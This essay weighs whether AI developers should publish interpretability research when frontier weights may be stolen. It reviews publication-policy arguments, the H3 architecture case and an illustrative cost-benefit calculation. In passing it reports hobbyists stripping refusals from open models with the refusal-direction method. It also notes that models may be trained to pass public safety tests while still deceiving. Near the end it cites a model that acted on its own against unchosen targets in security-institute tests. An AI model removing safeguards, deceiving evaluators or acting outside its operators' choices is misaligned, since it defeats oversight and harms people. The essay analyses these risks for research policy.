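In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn took his framework from biosecurity. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses helps defenders, and researchers can develop it without making a new virus. But if they make a virus more dangerous so they can study it, they certainly create a new threat and may not get a vaccine.

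Hobbhahn thinks general interpretability tools are more like the vaccine. If someone invented a tool that made any network easy to understand, safety researchers could immediately act on what they saw, such as by switching off a dangerous model. Someone who wanted a stronger model would still have to invent the improvement. He is less confident about research that explains one phenomenon very well, because it might give defenders almost no advantage. His example is Neel Nanda's study of grokking, in which a small network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training data. Hobbhahn thinks Nanda was right to publish, but sees some chance that the work will eventually lead to more capable models.

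Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, would decide case by case, weighing how much a result helps safety against how much it helps capabilities. They see very little risk in a paper that reports another circuit, and not much in work on probes. A basic insight into how networks learn could change how everyone trains them, so Hobbhahn and Chan would first show it to a few trusted people. They also warn that a handful of results will probably have most of the impact, so a record of harmless publications is poor evidence that a major result would be harmless too.

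Their post includes other researchers' opinions. Nanda wants a large, open field and opposes secrecy, partly because he thinks most research that would be harmful to publish isn't worth doing. Stephen Casper points out that many techniques for making a network more interpretable also make it worse at its task. A contributor named Lucius thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities only because it is still so bad, and expects real understanding to bring large gains.

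Nate Soares (2023) shares that expectation in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He would like a network of people from different organisations who share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He guessed then that the field was not yet close to dangerous insights and that closing it would hinder its growth. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct work on capabilities.

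There was broad agreement that interpretability research had added very little to capabilities by 2023, and the disagreement was mostly about what would happen if the research began to succeed.

### The Hungry Hungry Hippos dispute

The usual counterexample is H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), an architecture based on state space models. Most language models are Transformers, which use attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so they need less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

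In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tests that draw on Anthropic's interpretability research on induction heads. These are parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In one test, a model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer "2". In the other, it has to recall the token that came after a special marker.

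| Model | Recall the paired value | Recall the token after a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% |
| S4D (state space) | 86.0% | 35.6% |
| Gated State Spaces | 78.0% | 6.8% |
| H3 | 99.8% | 100% |

The researchers designed H3 to store particular tokens and compare tokens across a text, two things the older state space models did badly. It was also better at ordinary language, with a perplexity on web text of 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D and 20.6 for a Transformer of similar size. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer, at 19.6.

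*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about H3, said that designs like H3 were unlikely to become the state of the art, but gave them as a reason to take the risks of publication more seriously. Chan replied in a comment that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had led to real progress, let alone progress that lasted as models grew.

That reply is harder to defend in 2026. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a widely used successor to H3, describes H3 as the basis of the best-known state space architectures. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, list the designs of eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026, and five combine attention with layers that keep a running summary. But those layers belong to linear attention, a related family that helped inspire H3, and all eleven models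 still use some form of attention. Interpretability probably deserves a little of the credit, but it is hard to say how much.

H3 has almost no bearing on theft. Fu and colleagues didn't need anyone's closed weights, and a thief can't give a stolen model a new architecture without a lot of retraining. A state laboratory could use H3's ideas in its own next model without stealing anything.

### Which arguments apply to theft

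Two of Hobbhahn and Chan's points apply directly: publication is irreversible, and a few publications matter far more than the rest. But while any competent reader could cause the harm that comes from faster progress, only a reader who has the weights could cause the harm that comes from theft, so any estimate of that harm has to be multiplied by the chance that someone steals them.

Hobbhahn's distinction between general tools and detailed knowledge also holds up, though for a different reason. A thief can use a general tool on a stolen copy immediately, so the defenders' head start disappears, but many outside researchers can use the same tool on open models. Only the developer and the thief can directly use a probe trained on a closed model, so publishing one helps hardly anyone but the thief.

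Private sharing is much less safe against thieves. The H3 case study suggests learning from military research. It adds that interpretability researchers could be less strict because no adversary is trying really hard to get their work, but anyone who can steal frontier weights is such an adversary.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) provide the closest published framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which covers the misuse of AI research in general. They examine whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether attackers could apply it, and how much it would help defenders. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw in weeks, but there may be no such fix when an AI system imitates a person's voice.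 The problem is even clearer with stolen weights, because the developer can't patch the thief's copy.

### How much a publication would help

It is fairly easy to argue that theft is likely enough to plan for. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' work on AI and cyber risk were concerned that security at frontier companies lags behind the strategic value of their weights (FAS 2026). The better objection to publishing less is that theft matters here only if the thief takes the model the publication describes, or a close relative, while it is still worth using.

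The size of the thief's gain is more doubtful. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps people who were already close to finding it, while finished code helps those with less skill.

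The best argument for publishing less is that developers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A state's researchers might not need a paper's help, but other groups would. Hobbyists made thousands of models with the refusals removed after the refusal-direction paper came out, which supports this argument.

Hobbyists were working with small open models, though. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A stolen frontier model also takes substantial computing power and expertise to use. Many of the people who would benefit most from a published method couldn't run the model, and many of the groups that could have staff who could work out the method on their own.

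That leaves groups with plenty of chips and few researchers, such as a smaller state or a rich criminal organisation. The stolen model can help them apply a paper's methods, but it can also help them manage without the paper, so it isn't obvious whether better models make publications more or less useful to a thief.

### Whether withholding would work

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding a model back was futile. People often argue that holding back a paper is futile too, because another group will probably publish something similar soon.

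Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept rival publications as an excuse. They think researchers should choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow, because otherwise every group can blame the next one. That is a good answer about rivals, but it doesn't deal with theft. A thief who has the weights can repeat the research, so keeping a refusal direction secret, for example, achieves almost nothing.

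Withholding information works best when the weights don't reveal it, as with experts' grades for the model's answers or records of failed training runs. It works only if the thief doesn't get the developer's files, because a thief who takes the research files may well take drafts of unpublished papers too.

### What safety research would lose

According to Hobbhahn and Chan, publishing brings in newcomers who have no contacts in the field, lets strangers find mistakes, and makes researchers check their work more carefully because they know others will read it. A reader replying to Soares adds that interpretability is partly about building tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small fixes. On that view, secrecy does much more harm than it would if the field were waiting for one big theoretical insight.

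This is a strong argument for publishing methods but a weak one for publishing files that outsiders can't use or improve. Still, if a developer withholds findings, outsiders can't check its safety claims, as with the examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report.

Hobbhahn and Chan also give a reason for some secrecy unrelated to theft. If a safety test is public, developers may train their models to pass it, and the models might still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. They recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

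### An illustrative calculation

A developer that accepts all this could compare the expected cost of publishing an item with its value. It should withhold the item if

*t* × *H* × *m* > *B*

Here *t* is the chance that someone steals the relevant model while it is still worth using, and *H* is the harm the thief would then do. *m* is the fraction by which the item increases that harm, not counting anything the thief could have worked out alone. *B* is the value of outside researchers' use of the item.

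All the numbers in this example are invented. If *t* is 20% and *H* is $10 billion, then *t* × *H* is $2 billion.

| Item | *m* | Expected cost | *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for tracing circuits | 0.01% | $200,000 | $10 million | Publish |
| Trained probes for a closed model | 0.02% | $400,000 | $200,000 | Withhold |
| Expert-graded answers about weapons | 1% | $20 million | $1 million | Withhold |

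The chance of theft, *t*, makes little difference to the result in the first row. If theft were certain, the expected cost of publishing the method would rise only to $1 million, a tenth of its value. At the estimated *t*, the marginal gain *m* would have to be 50 times as high to justify withholding the method. For the probes, cost and value are close enough that the result reverses if *t* is below 10%.

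Nobody has a good estimate of *t*. Fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 7% chance that a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face would be confirmed before 2027 to have involved the theft of OpenAI weights, but that forecast covers only one incident. Because *t* can't exceed 100%, an estimate of 20% can be too low by at most a factor of five, while a guess about *m* could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

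The estimate of total harm, *H*, could be badly wrong too. If a thief could do $500 billion of damage, the expected cost of publishing the circuit method would equal its value. But *B* would probably rise as well, because safety research is worth more if it helps prevent disasters on that scale. Since *t* and *H* are the same for every publication about a given model, the choice of which ones to withhold depends on *m* and *B*, and *m* is harder to estimate.

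### Five ways to limit the risk

| Policy | What it leaves a weights-only thief | Cost to research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Methods, findings and files | None | Gives away files that few others can use |
| Publish methods, hold files | Methods and most findings | Small for closed models | A break-in may expose the files |
| Share with vetted groups | Whatever leaks | Excludes newcomers and many critics | More places to attack |
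| Delay until the model is retired | Little about the current model | Results arrive late | Newer models may be close relatives |
| Guard files as strictly as weights | Whatever the developer publishes | Slows the developer's own staff | Expensive |

Vetted sharing is the policy closest to what Soares wants, and it suits the danger he had in mind. It protects less well against theft, because each group given access is another target. If ten groups each had an independent 5% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Vetting also checks whether people are trustworthy, and trustworthy people may still protect their computers poorly.

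If a developer delayed publication as a compromise, it would have to wait until it had retired every model from the same pretraining run, not only the one it studied, because probes often still work on further-trained versions of a model. Outsiders would then get little from the research unless the developer also released the old weights.

A developer can guard its interpretability files more strictly and still publish its methods. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about rapid AI progress, extends RAND's five security levels by rating the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately. Interpretability files could have their own rating. They are awkward to protect because researchers use them every day, and a trained probe is small enough to send in an ordinary email.

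Developers should probably publish their methods but guard the interpretability files for closed models about as strictly as the weights. They should protect the most sensitive files first, because treating every old feature dictionary like the current weights would slow research for little benefit.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers' publications mostly fit the first half of that policy. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library in May 2025, it invited others to extend the tools and repeated Amodei's warning that understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published probe designs but did not release the trained probes, though Google has made public its feature dictionaries for its open Gemma models.

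The files tend to be public when the weights are, and private when they aren't. A developer worried about theft would do the same, but a simpler explanation is that almost nobody outside the company could use the files for a closed model. It is much less clear whether developers follow the second half of the policy, because nobody outside knows how well they protect their probes and dictionaries.

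Academic researchers are generally more open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious exploitation among the risks of interpretability, along with false confidence, failures in deployment and neglect of other safety work. Barez, Wu and colleagues still released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, such ready-made code helps less skilled readers most, and far more of those readers are students than thieves.

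### When the thief wants a safer copy

Some thieves would use safety research for its intended purpose. A state that used a stolen model in hospitals or power stations would want to know whether it cheats, ignores instructions or attacks other computers. Shevlane and Dafoe briefly discuss careless users as well as malicious ones, and note that the remedy for accidents may be to fix the technology itself. Published research could help a thief do that, which would also benefit the people whom the accidents would otherwise harm.

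But a more reliable copy is also more useful, so the thief may use it more. Suppose a state runs a stolen model on 100 projects, each of which causes 3 units of accidental harm and 2 units of deliberate harm, for a total of 500. Safety research cuts the accidental harm to 1 unit per project. The total then falls to 450 if the state expands to 150 projects, but rises to 600 if it expands to 200, even though each project is safer.

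The result also depends on what the thief means by "safe". Nanda expects that using interpretability to make models easier to steer would improve both safety and capabilities. A stolen model that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to cause an accident but also more likely to complete an attack. A criminal group that uses a copy for extortion would gain mostly from the second effect, so helping it make the model more reliable would harm everyone else.

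If the thief is a state, its use of published interpretability research could do good or harm. If the model might act on its own against targets nobody chose, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, research that prevents this is probably a benefit even when a thief uses it. The damage from such an accident could spread well beyond the country that stole the model, and the developer couldn't switch the copy off. Publishing research that only makes the model better at carrying out its operator's plans is harder to justify if the operator is a hostile intelligence agency.
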